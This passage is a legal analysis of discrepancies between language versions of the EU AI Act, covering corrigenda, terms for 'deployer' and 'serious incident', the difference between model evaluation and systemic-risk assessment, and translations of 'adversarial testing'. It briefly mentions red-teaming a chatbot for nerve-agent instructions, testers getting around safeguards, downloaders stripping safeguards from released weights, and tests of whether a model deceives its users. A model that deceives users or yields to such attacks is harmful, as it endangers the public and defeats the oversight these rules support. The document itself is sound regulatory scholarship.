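Read with the definition and the other language versions, the German article requires the same comparison with leading models as the English. An efficiency test would instead require a provider to measure how much its model achieves for the computing power it uses, so a small, efficient model might qualify while an inefficient frontier model might not. The rest of Article 51 rules this out. Its second paragraph presumes high-impact capabilities when training has used a great deal of computation, whether or not the developer used it well. Its third paragraph allows the Commission to change the thresholds as hardware becomes more efficient, so efficiency can affect where the threshold lies, but it isn't what the provider must measure.

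This difference is more likely to cause confusion than the missing exponent, because "hoher Wirkungsgrad" is a familiar technical phrase and the sentence makes sense with it. A provider below the computing threshold is most at risk, because it must judge its model's capabilities directly instead of relying on a number.

### Other changes to the definitions

Corrections to the definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" change less than they seem to. The Spanish Article 3(1) described an AI system as one that "puede" show an ability to adapt after deployment, and the corrigendum changes this to the subjunctive "pueda". The better view is that a fixed model can be an AI system under either wording. A Spanish bank with a fixed credit-scoring model might have read the old wording as requiring every AI system to be able to adapt, but that reading was never strong, because "puede"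 can also express a mere possibility, as "may" does in English.

The rewritten Lithuanian definition also keeps the same elements: some autonomy, possible adaptation, and inference from inputs to outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. It now refers to a system that may have an ability to adapt, instead of one that can "operate by adapting". The rewrite does not seem to change which ordinary products the definition covers.

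In the Slovenian definition of a general-purpose model, "splošno uporabnost" (general usefulness) becomes "splošnost" (generality). A developer could have taken the old wording to mean that customers find the model useful for many purposes, whereas generality concerns the model's own abilities. Under either wording, the developer has to test whether the model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, because the rest of the definition already requires this.

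The Spanish text also has a new word for deepfakes, whose use deployers must disclose under Article 50(4). The original term, "ultrasuplantación", suggests impersonation, which doesn't describe a fake photograph of a collapsed bridge. The corrected term, "ultrafalsificación", suggests forgery. The photograph needed a label under both terms, because the definition always expressly included objects, places and events.

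### Providers, operators and public authorities

Other errors concern who must act. The Czech correction comes from the draft of 16 March 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026). The other three corrections come from the September 2025 draft.

| Provision | Original wording | Corrected wording |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Article 19(1) | "Uživatelé" (users) keep the logs | "Poskytovatelé" (providers) keep the logs |
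| German Article 111(2) | "Betreiber" (deployers) | "Akteure" (operators) |
| Swedish Article 3(3) | A body that "har" (has) an AI system | A body that "låter utveckla" (has someone develop) an AI system |
| Slovenian Article 49(3) | "javni organi, institucije" (public authorities, institutions) | "javni organi, ali institucije" (public authorities, or institutions) |

Logs are records that a high-risk system generates automatically while it runs, and investigators need them to find out why it failed. The Czech sentence on logs refers to the "uživatel" (user), a term the final Czech text does not define. That text calls a deployer "zavádějící subjekt", so the sentence may be left over from a draft written before "deployer" replaced "user".

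In the English version of the Act, providers must keep the logs under Article 19 and deployers must keep them under Article 26(6), each to the extent that the logs are under their control. In the uncorrected Czech version, both articles give this duty to the system's users, so the provider has no duty to keep logs. If a Czech employer uses a recruitment tool that runs on the provider's servers, the employer may have no control over the logs, in which case nobody has to keep them under the Czech version.

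A Czech lawyer can work out who must keep the logs without consulting another language version. Article 16 lists keeping the logs referred to in Article 19 among the provider's obligations. Context, purpose and the English version all indicate that the duty is the provider's, whether or not the Official Journal has published the correction. The duty does not apply before December 2027.

The same draft corrects a missing "and" in the title of Article 50 and an extra full stop in Article 57 as equally "obvious" errors.

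Article 111(2) exempts the operators of existing high-risk systems unless the design later changes significantly. The German version used "Betreiber" for "operators", which limited the exemption to deployers. A careful reading of the German could therefore lead the provider of an unchanged recruitment tool to conclude that the general rules still applied to it, and that it needed a conformity assessment for a product it had sold for years.

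In recital 177, the same word had the opposite effect. Under the English text, the operators of older systems intended for public authorities should comply by 2 August 2030. The German text mentioned only deployers, so a supplier could think that the deadline applied only to the authority. The corrigendum changes both places to "Akteure in Bezug auf", literally "actors in relation to" the systems.

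Even before the correction, the Court would almost certainly have applied the exemption in Article 111(2) to all operators, because Article 3 defines deployers and operators separately and the Spanish text uses "operadores". The exemption would also achieve little if it did not protect providers, who have most of the duties for high-risk systems. A German provider that relied on the old text would have paid for an assessment it did not need.

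Machine translation can hide this error. Yesiltuna translates "Betreiber" as "operator", its everyday English equivalent. A compliance officer who put the faulty German sentence through a translation program could get a correct English sentence and conclude that the two versions agree. To find the mistake, the officer would need to compare the German sentence with the German definitions.

The English definition of a provider includes a body that "has an AI system or a general-purpose AI model developed". The Swedish translation omitted "developed", so anyone who had a system and placed it on the market under their own name became its provider. The Czech version correctly uses "nechává vyvíjet" (has something developed).

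For high-risk systems the difference is small, because Article 25 treats a company as the provider if it puts its name on such a system after someone else has put it on the market. Article 25 has no such rule for general-purpose models. If a Stockholm company buys a finished but unreleased model from a foreign laboratory and releases it under its own name, the old Swedish wording makes the company the provider, and it must carry out the model evaluation if the model has systemic risk. The corrected wording requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and the company did neither. The duty would more naturally fall on the laboratory, if the sale itself counts as placing the model on the EU market.

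An advantage of the wider Swedish reading is that it guarantees that someone European regulators can easily reach has to test the model. In Inter-Environnement Bruxelles, the Court preferred an isolated Italian word out of a similar concern for the law's purpose, but nobody had corrected the Italian text. The Swedish wording looks like a misreading of an English sentence, and the institutions have treated it as one. The corrected definition is therefore the safer guide, although the Court could still hold the Stockholm company responsible on another basis.

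**Slovenian public authorities.** Under Article 49(3), public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database, as must EU institutions and agencies. The original Slovenian text listed "public authorities, institutions, bodies, offices or agencies of the Union". The words "of the Union" could apply to the whole list, so a Slovenian ministry might conclude that only EU authorities had to register. The correction adds "ali" (or) after "public authorities" to separate the two groups.

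The rule's purpose counts against the narrower reading. Providers register their systems separately, and the deployers' entries show which authorities use them. National authorities carry out most of the policing, benefits administration and border control that Annex III covers, so without their entries the database would contain little about public use. Entries on policing and border control go into a section closed to the public, but the Commission and certain national authorities can consult it. The ministry must register under either wording, but the first could have led it to overlook the duty.

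### Five words for "deployer"

Article 3(4) of the Act defines a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority". Yesiltuna describes two competing proposals that the final Act did not adopt. The Council wanted to keep the term "user" and define it as the body "under whose authority the system is used", which would have made it clearer that a hospital, not the doctor using the system, has the duties. Parliament's environment and health committee wanted a separate category of "end recipients" to distinguish patients from the doctors who use AI to treat them.

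Parliament said it replaced "user" with "deployer" because the AI community uses that term and because "user" would conflict with the GDPR. Yesiltuna considers this explanation incomplete, since the GDPR does not define "user" and uses the word only three times, all in recitals. A better explanation is that several product-safety laws, including those on medical devices and machinery, already used "user" in their own ways. Changing the English word avoided those conflicts, but some translations created new ones.

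| Language | Word for "deployer" | Literal meaning | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Betreiber | One who runs something | The operator of a plant, or every "operator" under the Act |
| French | déployeur | One who deploys | The company that installs the system |
| Italian | deployer | English loanword | The software team that releases the system |
| Spanish | responsable del despliegue | The party responsible for deployment | A project manager or installer |
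| Dutch | gebruiksverantwoordelijke | The party responsible for use | The data controller under the GDPR |

The definition rules out all five misreadings, but a company may assign the work before anyone reads the definition. An Italian bank that buys a credit-scoring system may assume that the "deployer" is the vendor's technical team, and leave that team to produce the fundamental rights impact assessment that the bank is required to do.

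Yesiltuna points out that the Dutch term for "deployer" copies the structure of "verwerkingsverantwoordelijke", the Dutch GDPR's word for a data controller, who decides why and how to use personal data. The resemblance helps readers see that a deployer has responsibilities. But the two roles depend on different tests. A company that uses an AI system under its own authority but handles personal data only on a client's instructions is a deployer and not a controller. It could wrongly leave its AI Act duties to the client along with the controller's GDPR duties.

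Translating from one non-English version into another can cause further errors. Slovak uses "nasadzujúci subjekt" (deploying body) for a deployer and "prevádzkovateľ" for an operator. But "prevádzkovateľ" is also the natural translation of "Betreiber", the German term for a deployer, so a Slovak subsidiary that translates its German parent's compliance manual could extend every deployer's duty to all operators. In the Slovak GDPR, "prevádzkovateľ" also means the data controller.

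### Serious incidents in Hungarian

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of several kinds of harm, including death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The Hungarian version used the term "súlyos váratlan esemény" (serious unexpected event). The September draft replaces it with "súlyos incidens" (serious incident) in eleven numbered corrections, one of which reprints all of Article 73.

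The old Hungarian definition referred to an "unexpected event or malfunction", in which "unexpected" grammatically modified only "event". A provider therefore had to report a malfunction that caused serious harm even if it had predicted the malfunction.

It was less certain whether the duty covered harm without a malfunction. Suppose a system ranks emergency calls by urgency, and the provider's tests have shown that it underrates two calls in a hundred. A caller dies after one of these errors. The provider could argue that the system worked within its known limits, so there was no malfunction, and that the error was expected, so there was no unexpected event. The second argument fails if the text says "incident", because the provider cannot escape the duty simply by having predicted the harm. It may still be debatable in English whether a known error rate can produce an "incident".

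The provider has the following duties under Article 73 only because the caller's death counts as a "serious unexpected event". It must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, which includes assessing the risk and taking corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

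The problem is worse during trials. Article 60 allows providers to test some high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, but requires them to report serious incidents and to limit the damage immediately or suspend the test. A good test plan lists the failures testers expect. Under the old Hungarian wording, a more thorough list would mean fewer failures counted as unexpected, so a careful provider would have less to report than a careless one.

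The same objection applies to general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk must identify and reduce those risks in advance, and recital 115 requires them to report serious incidents that happen despite these efforts, so it covers failures they foresaw but did not prevent. The Dutch "ernstig incident" and the Slovak "závažný incident" do not imply surprise either. Under the Court's method, a serious incident is reportable whether or not anyone expected it, and this was already true before the correction.

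One of the Hungarian corrections also widens a reporting duty. Under Article 57(16), authorities publish reports on regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision. Under the old text, the reports had to cover "serious unexpected events", but under the corrected text they must cover "incidents" of any severity. An authority that followed the old wording could have left out the minor failures that other developers might learn most from.

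A smaller error in the Dutch version of Article 73 is that its last two paragraphs are both numbered 11. The first of them limits the reporting duty for AI in medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and a Dutch manufacturer following English guidance on "Article 73(10)" could have trouble finding it. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026), the draft of 17 April 2026, renumbers that paragraph as 10 without changing the duty.

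The Hungarian wording changed long before anyone had to report under it for high-risk systems. But the reporting duty for models with systemic risk had applied since 2 August 2025, so Hungarian providers of those models probably worked with the "unexpected" version for about two months before the change.

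## Assessment and evaluation

Article 55(1) of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk two duties that sound alike in many languages. They must test the model under point (a), and under point (b) they must work out what large-scale risks it poses in the EU and reduce them. The English version uses a different word for each duty, requiring providers to "perform model evaluation" and to "assess" systemic risks. The German, French, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both, so a provider that reads only one of these versions might conclude that thorough testing satisfies both points.

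### Article 55(1) in six languages

The English wording below is from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The other five versions are the texts the Council prepared for adoption in May 2024.

| Version | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| English | perform model evaluation | assess and mitigate possible systemic risks |
| Dutch | een modelevaluatie uitvoeren | mogelijke systeemrisico's beoordelen en beperken |
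| German | eine Modellbewertung durchführen | mögliche systemische Risiken bewerten und mindern |
| French | effectuent une évaluation des modèles | évaluent et atténuent les risques systémiques éventuels |
| Spanish | evaluarán los modelos | evaluarán y mitigarán los posibles riesgos sistémicos |
| Italian | effettuano una valutazione dei modelli | valutano e attenuano i possibili rischi sistemici |

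In all six versions, the evaluation in point (a) includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or behave harmfully). Point (b) also covers the sources of the risks and risks that may stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.

The Council of the European Union's Dutch text keeps the English distinction between "evaluate" and "assess" beyond Article 55. Under Article 56, the AI Office and the member states' AI Board "evalueren" whether companies achieve the aims of a code of practice, and "beoordelen" whether the code covers the legal duties. The Council's German text uses "bewerten" for both verbs, and its French text uses "évaluent" for both. The single word in German and French is therefore a consistent choice of vocabulary, so a corrigendum is unlikely.

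The Council of the European Union's Spanish text also differs by moving the sources of risk to the end of point (b), with "así como el origen de dichos riesgos" (as well as the origin of those risks). In French, "leurs origines, qui peuvent découler du développement" could grammatically mean that the origins, not the risks, stem from development. The Spanish word order rules this out. Under either reading, the provider has the same duty to examine both the risks and their origins.

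### Could testing be the whole risk assessment?

A German provider could argue that by evaluating the model, finding the risks and reducing them, it has already done what point (b) requires. This argument is stronger than one based on the shared word alone, because the stated purpose of point (a) is "systemische Risiken zu ermitteln und zu mindern" (to identify and mitigate systemic risks), and point (b) requires the provider to "bewerten" and "mindern" such risks. The EU's drafting convention of using the same term for the same concept also seems to support the argument.

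An English-speaking provider could make much the same argument, because "evaluate" and "assess" are near-synonyms in ordinary English and the Act defines neither. A reader could infer from the two words that there are two activities, but not how they differ.

The rest of the Act counts heavily against a provider who claims that testing a model satisfies point (b). Points (a) and (b) are separate items in a list of duties, and point (b) would add almost nothing if that claim were right. The provider also evaluates different things under each point, a model under point (a) and systemic risks "at Union level" under point (b). The German text names the model in the noun itself, since "Modellbewertung" can only mean the evaluation of a model.

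The list of risk sources in point (b) is also too broad for testing to cover. Laboratory tests can show that a model gives useful instructions for a cyberattack, but not how many people will have access to the model or whether the provider could withdraw it after release. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk may come from a model's reach or from its foreseeable effects. The risk must also be able to spread widely along the value chain, meaning the companies that supply the model and build on it. Recital 110 lists "release and distribution strategies" among the factors that influence these risks.

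Recital 114 also separates evaluation and assessment in time. Providers should evaluate the model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and should assess and mitigate risks continuously, for example by monitoring the model after release and cooperating with other companies in the value chain. Because risk assessment must continue after release, providers cannot meet that duty with tests finished before launch.

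A provider can find all of this context in its own language version. Under the Court of Justice's method, all six versions almost certainly impose the same duty to test the model and separately assess the risks from its development, release and use.

The use of "Bewertung" for both "assessment" and "evaluation" may still affect how a company divides the work. An English-speaking company is likely to notice two tasks and may give them to different teams. A German compliance officer who enters "Bewertung" once in a project plan may give both tasks to the engineers who run the tests, leaving nobody responsible for asking who will be able to download the model.

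### A provider with test results only

Suppose a Munich company has trained a model with systemic risk. In the tests reported in its file for the AI Office, the model refused nearly all requests for help with weapons, and outside testers rarely got around its safeguards. The company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download, and to sell software firms access to the model. The file does not cover either plan.

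| Source of risk in point (b) | What the tests show | What the file lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Development | What the finished model can and will do | Whether someone could steal the model before release, or whether choices made in training created the risk |
| Placing on the market | How well the safeguards work in the company's own version | Whether people who download the weights could remove the safeguards, and what the company could do about it |
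| Use | How the model responds to the testers' requests | How many people will use it, which tools customers will connect it to, and how the company would notice misuse |

Under the English version, the company has evaluated its model but has not assessed its systemic risks. Under the Dutch version, it has likewise carried out the "modelevaluatie" but has not met the duty to "beoordelen" those risks.

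In German, the file contains a "Modellbewertung" but no "Bewertung" of the risks from release and use. In French, it contains an "évaluation des modèles" but no "évaluation" of those risks, and in Italian it lacks the corresponding "valutazione". Under these three versions, the company can say that it has carried out an evaluation, but it has done only half of what they require. The gap may be easiest to see in Spanish, where the sentence ends with the origin of the risks as a separate thing to evaluate.

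The company's best defence is the same in every language. Because a systemic risk is by definition specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, the company could argue that its tests found nothing dangerous and that no risk remains to be assessed. But the tests show only that the model refuses harmful requests while its safeguards are in place, and the company is about to release a version whose safeguards others may be able to remove. The company can argue under Article 52 that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but point (b) applies until the Commission accepts that argument.

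Good test results can shorten the remaining work. If tests without the safeguards also showed that the model was little help to an attacker, the company would still have to write an analysis of the release, but a brief one might be enough.

### How the Code of Practice divides the work

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out assessment and evaluation in more detail than Article 55. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts wrote with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. According to the Commission's page about the Code, only the safety and security chapter, one of three, concerns Article 55.

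In that chapter, model evaluation is one part of a longer process. The provider first identifies the systemic risks that its model could pose. It then analyses each one in five ways:

- gathering information that does not depend on the model, for example from research literature, past incidents and interviews with experts
- running model evaluations
- modelling how the risk could lead to harm
- estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be
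- monitoring the model after release

Finally, the provider uses criteria it set in advance to decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them before going ahead.

The Munich company's file covers the second item on the list and perhaps part of the third. *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, mentions other documents that signatories must keep. These include the criteria for accepting a risk and estimates of when future models might exceed the highest risk tiers. No test produces either, although test results help with the estimates.

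The Code is useful evidence of how specialists understand the two duties, but it cannot settle what Article 55 means, because it is voluntary and the Court does not have to follow it. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The Code officially exists only in English. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risks, offers AI-generated translations on its *Code of Practice Explorer* website and asks readers to report mistakes. These translations have no official status, so if one differs from the English, a company cannot argue that the two are equally authentic, as it could with two language versions of the Act.

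A translator who follows the Act's vocabulary will use "Bewertung" in German or "évaluation" in French for both "evaluation" and "assessment", so the distinction will be lost again. The Code's structure should still be clear in translation, because the Code treats model evaluations as a step within "systemic risk analysis", and both languages have a separate word for "analysis".

The European Commission has translated other guidance on the same duties, including its guidelines on who has to comply, published in Slovak as *Usmernenia Komisie o rozsahu povinností poskytovateľov modelov AI na všeobecné účely* (2025). A Slovak provider can therefore find out in Slovak whether Article 55 applies to it, but has to read the Code's suggestions for complying in English.

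This could change, because Article 56 allows the Commission to approve a code by an implementing act and give it general validity in the EU. The Commission would presumably have to publish such an act in all the official languages. Translators would then have to decide how to distinguish "evaluation" from "assessment" in a document that uses both words throughout.

The German text of Article 56 calls a code of practice a "Praxisleitfaden", except in the last paragraph, where it uses "Verhaltenskodex" (code of conduct). Article 95 uses the same term for voluntary codes, which have a different purpose. A German reader could therefore look for the wrong code when reading the last paragraph of Article 56, which allows the Commission to set common rules if the code of practice is not ready in time or is inadequate.

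### One English "assessment", several translations

English also uses one term where other languages use several. "Assessment" refers to the conformity assessment of a high-risk system, the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, and the Commission's review of a provider's alternative means of compliance.

| English | German | French | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conformity assessment | Konformitätsbewertung | évaluation de la conformité | evaluación de la conformidad | valutazione della conformità |
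| fundamental rights impact assessment | Grundrechte-Folgenabschätzung | analyse d'impact | evaluación de impacto | valutazione d'impatto |
| assessment of alternative means, Article 53(4) | bewerten | appréciation | evaluación | approvazione |
| assessment of alternative means, Article 55(2) | bewerten | appréciation | evaluación | valutazione |

A conformity assessment examines the AI system itself, whereas a fundamental rights impact assessment examines how one deployer will use it. Before a public hospital uses an AI system to triage emergency patients, it must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also identify the people affected and the harm they could suffer, and set out who will supervise the system and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong. The provider cannot do this in advance for every hospital that buys the system.

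An English-speaking hospital manager who receives the provider's conformity documents might think that "the assessment" is finished. The German and French translations make this mistake less likely than the English draft the negotiators worked on. "Folgenabschätzung" means an estimate of consequences, and "analyse d'impact" uses a different noun from "évaluation de la conformité".

The German and French terms for the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act also resemble the GDPR's names for a data protection impact assessment, "Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung" and "analyse d'impact relative à la protection des données". A hospital could assume that its existing privacy assessment is enough, and the English terms could lead to the same mistake. Under Article 27, the hospital can build on that assessment but must also cover other fundamental rights. Because Article 27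 lists what the assessment must contain, the choice between "assessment", "Abschätzung" and "analyse" does not change the duty.

A translation difference would be more serious in the Commission's review of alternative means of compliance. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. The French "appréciation" is compatible with the English "assessment" here. It suggests a judgement, perhaps with some discretion, but the Commission must make a judgement to decide whether something is adequate.

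In the Council of the European Union's Italian text of May 2024, Article 53(4) requires providers of ordinary general-purpose models to submit their alternative means of compliance for the Commission's approval ("approvazione"). An Italian developer that has not signed the Code could conclude that it cannot release its model until the Commission approves. In the other versions, the developer must demonstrate compliance and the Commission assesses it, but the article does not make release depend on the Commission's consent.

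The best argument against an approval requirement is in the Italian text itself. Article 55(2) uses "valutazione" (assessment) in a nearly identical sentence about models with systemic risk. The Act is unlikely to require approval for ordinary models but only an assessment for the most dangerous ones. Article 53 also sets no deadline or procedure for approval. The Court would very probably read both articles as requiring an assessment.

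The same Italian sentence omits the reference to harmonised standards, which the German, French and Spanish versions include. Read literally, it would still require a developer that follows a harmonised standard but no code to seek approval. That would defeat the purpose of the regulation's previous sentence, which presumes that such a developer complies. Italian companies should check both points in the Official Journal, since the institutions may have corrected the sentence before publication. If they did not, the likely harm is a delayed release while the developer waits for approval it does not need.

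### Evaluations by the AI Office

The AI Office can also evaluate general-purpose models itself. Under the English text in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, it can do this to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information the provider has supplied is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks this way, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The AI Office must consult the AI Board first, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

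In English, "evaluation" refers both to a provider's duty under Article 55 and to a power of the AI Office under Article 92. A provider must still run its own tests even though the AI Office may run some later. Both articles cover general-purpose models, but under Article 92 the AI Office evaluates them to assess compliance or investigate risks.

The AI Office could see from the file alone that the Munich company had not analysed the risks from release and use, so it could establish a breach of point (b) without running any tests. If it doubted the company's test results, however, it might have to repeat the tests, which would require access to the model.

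The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and demand at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that records what the evaluators do. When appointing an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

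The Official Journal published this regulation in all 24 languages. The Dutch text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, keeps the distinction from Article 55. It uses "evaluatie" for the evaluation of a model and "beoordeling" for the assessment of an expert's independence.

A provider has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings against it by the Commission, and can reply in any official EU language. The Munich company can reply in German, but officials who work in English will have to decide whether each "Bewertung" means tests or a risk assessment. The company can avoid confusion by always stating what is being evaluated or assessed, as in "Bewertung des Modells" and "Bewertung der systemischen Risiken". The shorter "Risikobewertung" is less safe, because in the German version of ISO's vocabulary it means only the last step of a risk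 assessment.

Comparing language versions does not reveal every mistake in this regulation. Article 3(5) allows providers to object that an expert is not independent, but Article 3(6), on dismissing the expert, refers to objections under paragraph 4 instead of paragraph 5. The Dutch version has the same error.

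## Testing, benchmarks and accuracy

A provider that knows it must test its system or model still has to decide what kind of test to run, how advanced the method must be, and which figure counts as a good result. The Act's guidance on these choices depends on "adversarial testing", "state of the art", "benchmark", "accuracy" and "robustness", none of which it defines. Several translators chose words that already mean something else to lawyers or engineers. The German and French wording below again comes from the Council's texts of May 2024, so companies should check it against the Official Journal.

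### Adversarial testing

Article 55(1)(a) requires adversarial testing, which developers often call red teaming. For example, testers may try to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent.

| Version | Wording | Literal meaning | Test it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | adversarial testing | Testing that involves an opponent | Attacks on the model, if the reader knows the field |
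| German | Angriffstests | Attack tests | Attacks on the model, or on the computers that run it |
| French | essais contradictoires | Tests in which both sides are heard | A joint test by the provider and another party |
| Spanish | pruebas de simulación de adversarios | Tests that simulate adversaries | People playing the part of attackers |
| Italian | test contraddittorio (adversarial testing) | As in French, with the English term added | A joint test, until the reader reaches the brackets |

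The wording in the Council of the EU's French text is the most misleading. In French court procedure, the "principe du contradictoire" gives each party the right to see and answer the other's evidence, and both parties may attend a technical examination called an "expertise contradictoire". English lawyers use "adversarial" in a similar sense in the term "adversarial proceedings", which probably explains the translation.

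A French lawyer who had never heard of red teaming might therefore invite an outside expert, agree on the questions in advance and record both sides' comments. This procedure would be fair, but it would not work well as an attack, because engineers who know the 200 questions beforehand can block exactly those, and the model may still answer them when they are slightly reworded.

The German term is much closer to the intended meaning, but "Angriff" (attack) is also a common word in computer security. A security team could take "Angriffstests" as an instruction to break into the company's servers. The Council of the European Union's German text makes this reading less likely, because it refers to attack tests "beim Modell" (on the model), and Article 55(1)(d) deals separately with the cybersecurity of the model and its physical infrastructure.

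The German and Spanish terms could also make the test too narrow. Testers who set up a situation in which a model might deceive its users are doing adversarial testing, even though nobody is attacking the model or simulating a criminal.

Under the Court's method, the French term must have the same meaning as the terms in the other versions. The stated purpose of the tests in Article 55 is to identify and mitigate systemic risks, and attacking the model serves that purpose better than holding a hearing. Recital 114 allows "internal or independent external testing", and Annex XI, on the documents a provider must keep, mentions internal adversarial testing and gives red teaming as an example. When a provider tests a model internally, there is no second party to hear. A French reader can find all of this in the French version alone.

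The two readings are compatible, as they were in Dun & Bradstreet. A provider could attack its model while an observer watched. But the context does not support combining the readings here. The Act expressly accepts internal tests, so an observer is optional.

A team at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, proposed that independent third parties evaluate the most capable models to avoid conflicts of interest, and called for clarifications in the Act. The proposal would add an independence requirement that Article 55 does not contain in any language, though a French provider could mistake "contradictoires" for one.

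For high-risk systems, the attacker is usually a real outsider. The AI Office (2025), in slides on AI and cybersecurity, lists resilience against adversarial attacks among the requirements for these systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, summarises the attacks the Act covers, including manipulated datasets, inputs designed to trigger mistakes, and attempts to extract confidential information. The German word "Angriff" is right for these. Under Article 55, by contrast, the provider normally asks someone to carry out the attack.

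### Different words for "testing"

The Act covers testing before sale in Article 9, in regulatory sandboxes in Article 57, and in real-world conditions outside the sandboxes in Article 60. The English version uses "testing" almost throughout, while the French and German versions vary the term.

| Provision | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9(6) | testing | essais | Testen |
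| Article 9(8) | testing | tests | Testen |
| Article 57(5), sandbox activities | testing | mise à l'essai | Testen |
| Article 57(5), real-world tests | testing | essais | Tests |
| Article 57(11) | testing | tests | Erprobung |
| Article 57(12) | experimentation | expérimentation | Erprobung |
| Article 60 | testing | essais | Tests |

The EU's drafting convention is to use one term for each concept, so "essais" and "tests" would seem to be different activities in the French text. A careful French provider might take "essais" to mean formal trials of the finished product and "tests" to mean quick checks by its developers. It could then conclude that the fixed metrics and thresholds in paragraph 8 apply to "tests" but not to the "essais" in paragraph 6.

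The French text uses different words for testing in paragraphs 6 and 8, but the variation is stylistic and has no legal meaning. Paragraph 8 sets out when and how to carry out the testing that paragraph 6 requires, and it covers testing both during development and before sale. The German text uses the same word in both paragraphs.

The German text of Article 57 uses "Erprobung", which suggests trying something out over a period of time, for both "testing" and "experimentation". The difference in wording has little effect, because under Article 57(12) sandbox participants remain liable for harm to third parties under the ordinary liability rules.

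The wording around these terms matters more. The English version of Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". The German version says they must "stets" (always) work in line with that purpose, while the French version says they must work "de manière conforme à leur destination" (in accordance with their purpose), with no word for "consistently".

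A recruitment tool might give the same application 71 points on Monday and 64 on Tuesday. An English-speaking tester would look for this by running the same application several times. A French tester might run it once and find nothing wrong. A German tester who took "stets" ("always") literally would have to fail almost any AI system, since nearly all sometimes make mistakes.

Paragraph 8 requires the provider to test against probabilistic thresholds set in advance, which corrects both misreadings. A provider cannot show from a single run that its tool gives stable scores for 95% of applications, and a 95% threshold would be unnecessary if the tool had to be right every time. In all three languages, the provider must show that the system performs reliably enough for its purpose.

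The versions also differ slightly on timing. In English, testing takes place "as appropriate, at any time" during development, and the French is similar. The German "zu jedem geeigneten Zeitpunkt" can mean "at any suitable time" or "at every suitable time", and the second reading would require more rounds of testing. All three versions require testing before the system goes on the market, so the difference affects only the earlier rounds.

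The language versions diverge more clearly in Article 57(11). If sandbox participants discover a significant risk, the German text requires "sofortigen und angemessenen" (immediate and adequate) mitigation, while the French requires only appropriate measures and the English only "adequate mitigation". "Sofortigen" is probably left over from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which required immediate mitigation. A participant can satisfy all three versions by acting at once, and a slow response to a serious danger would hardly be adequate anyway. A participant that needs a week to repair a fault can avoid the question of timing by pausing the tests in the meantime.

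The French text of Article 60 requires most providers to register real-world tests in the non-public part of the EU database, whereas the German text refers them to Article 71(4). That paragraph keeps information about these tests from the public unless the provider agrees to publish it, so the practical result is much the same.

### State of the art

Article 55 requires model evaluation with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The German equivalent, "Stand der Technik", is one of three levels in German technical law. The levels differ in how established a method must be before the law expects companies to use it. The Federal Constitutional Court explained them in 1978, in a case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar.

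The right-hand column applies the levels to a test of whether a chatbot's safeguards stop people from obtaining instructions for weapons.

| German level | What it requires | What the test protocol would need |
|---|---|---|
| Allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik (generally accepted rules of technology) | Methods that most practitioners accept and have proved in use | A published set of harmful requests that most developers already use |
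| Stand der Technik (state of the art) | Advanced methods that work in practice, even if few companies use them yet | Also skilled human attackers, and software that searches for new ways around the safeguards |
| Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik (state of science and technology) | Precautions based on the latest scientific knowledge, even if nobody can yet carry them out | Also attacks known only from recent research, and no release if the provider cannot test for a danger that researchers have identified |

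Building rules typically use the lowest level, pollution law the middle one and nuclear law the highest. A German compliance lawyer will naturally place Article 55 at the middle level.

The German Article 8(1) combines wording from two levels of the scale and so fits neither. It requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of the "allgemein anerkannten Stand der Technik", with the adjective taken from the lowest level and the noun from the middle one. Article 50(2), on marking AI-generated content, uses the same phrase. A German provider could argue that only widely accepted methods count, while an authority could reply that "Stand der Technik" requires more than common practice.

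The phrase is simply a translation of "generally acknowledged state of the art". Given the Court's warning in CILFIT about national meanings, the German scale cannot determine what the Act requires, but it is still useful for thinking about the possible answers.

In every language version, Articles 8 and 50 refer to what the field generally acknowledges, and Article 55 does not. An effective new test method used by only two laboratories could already belong to the state of the art under Article 55, while under Article 8 the provider of a recruitment tool could probably wait until more of the field had accepted it. The stricter standard suits Article 55 because that article covers the most capable models.

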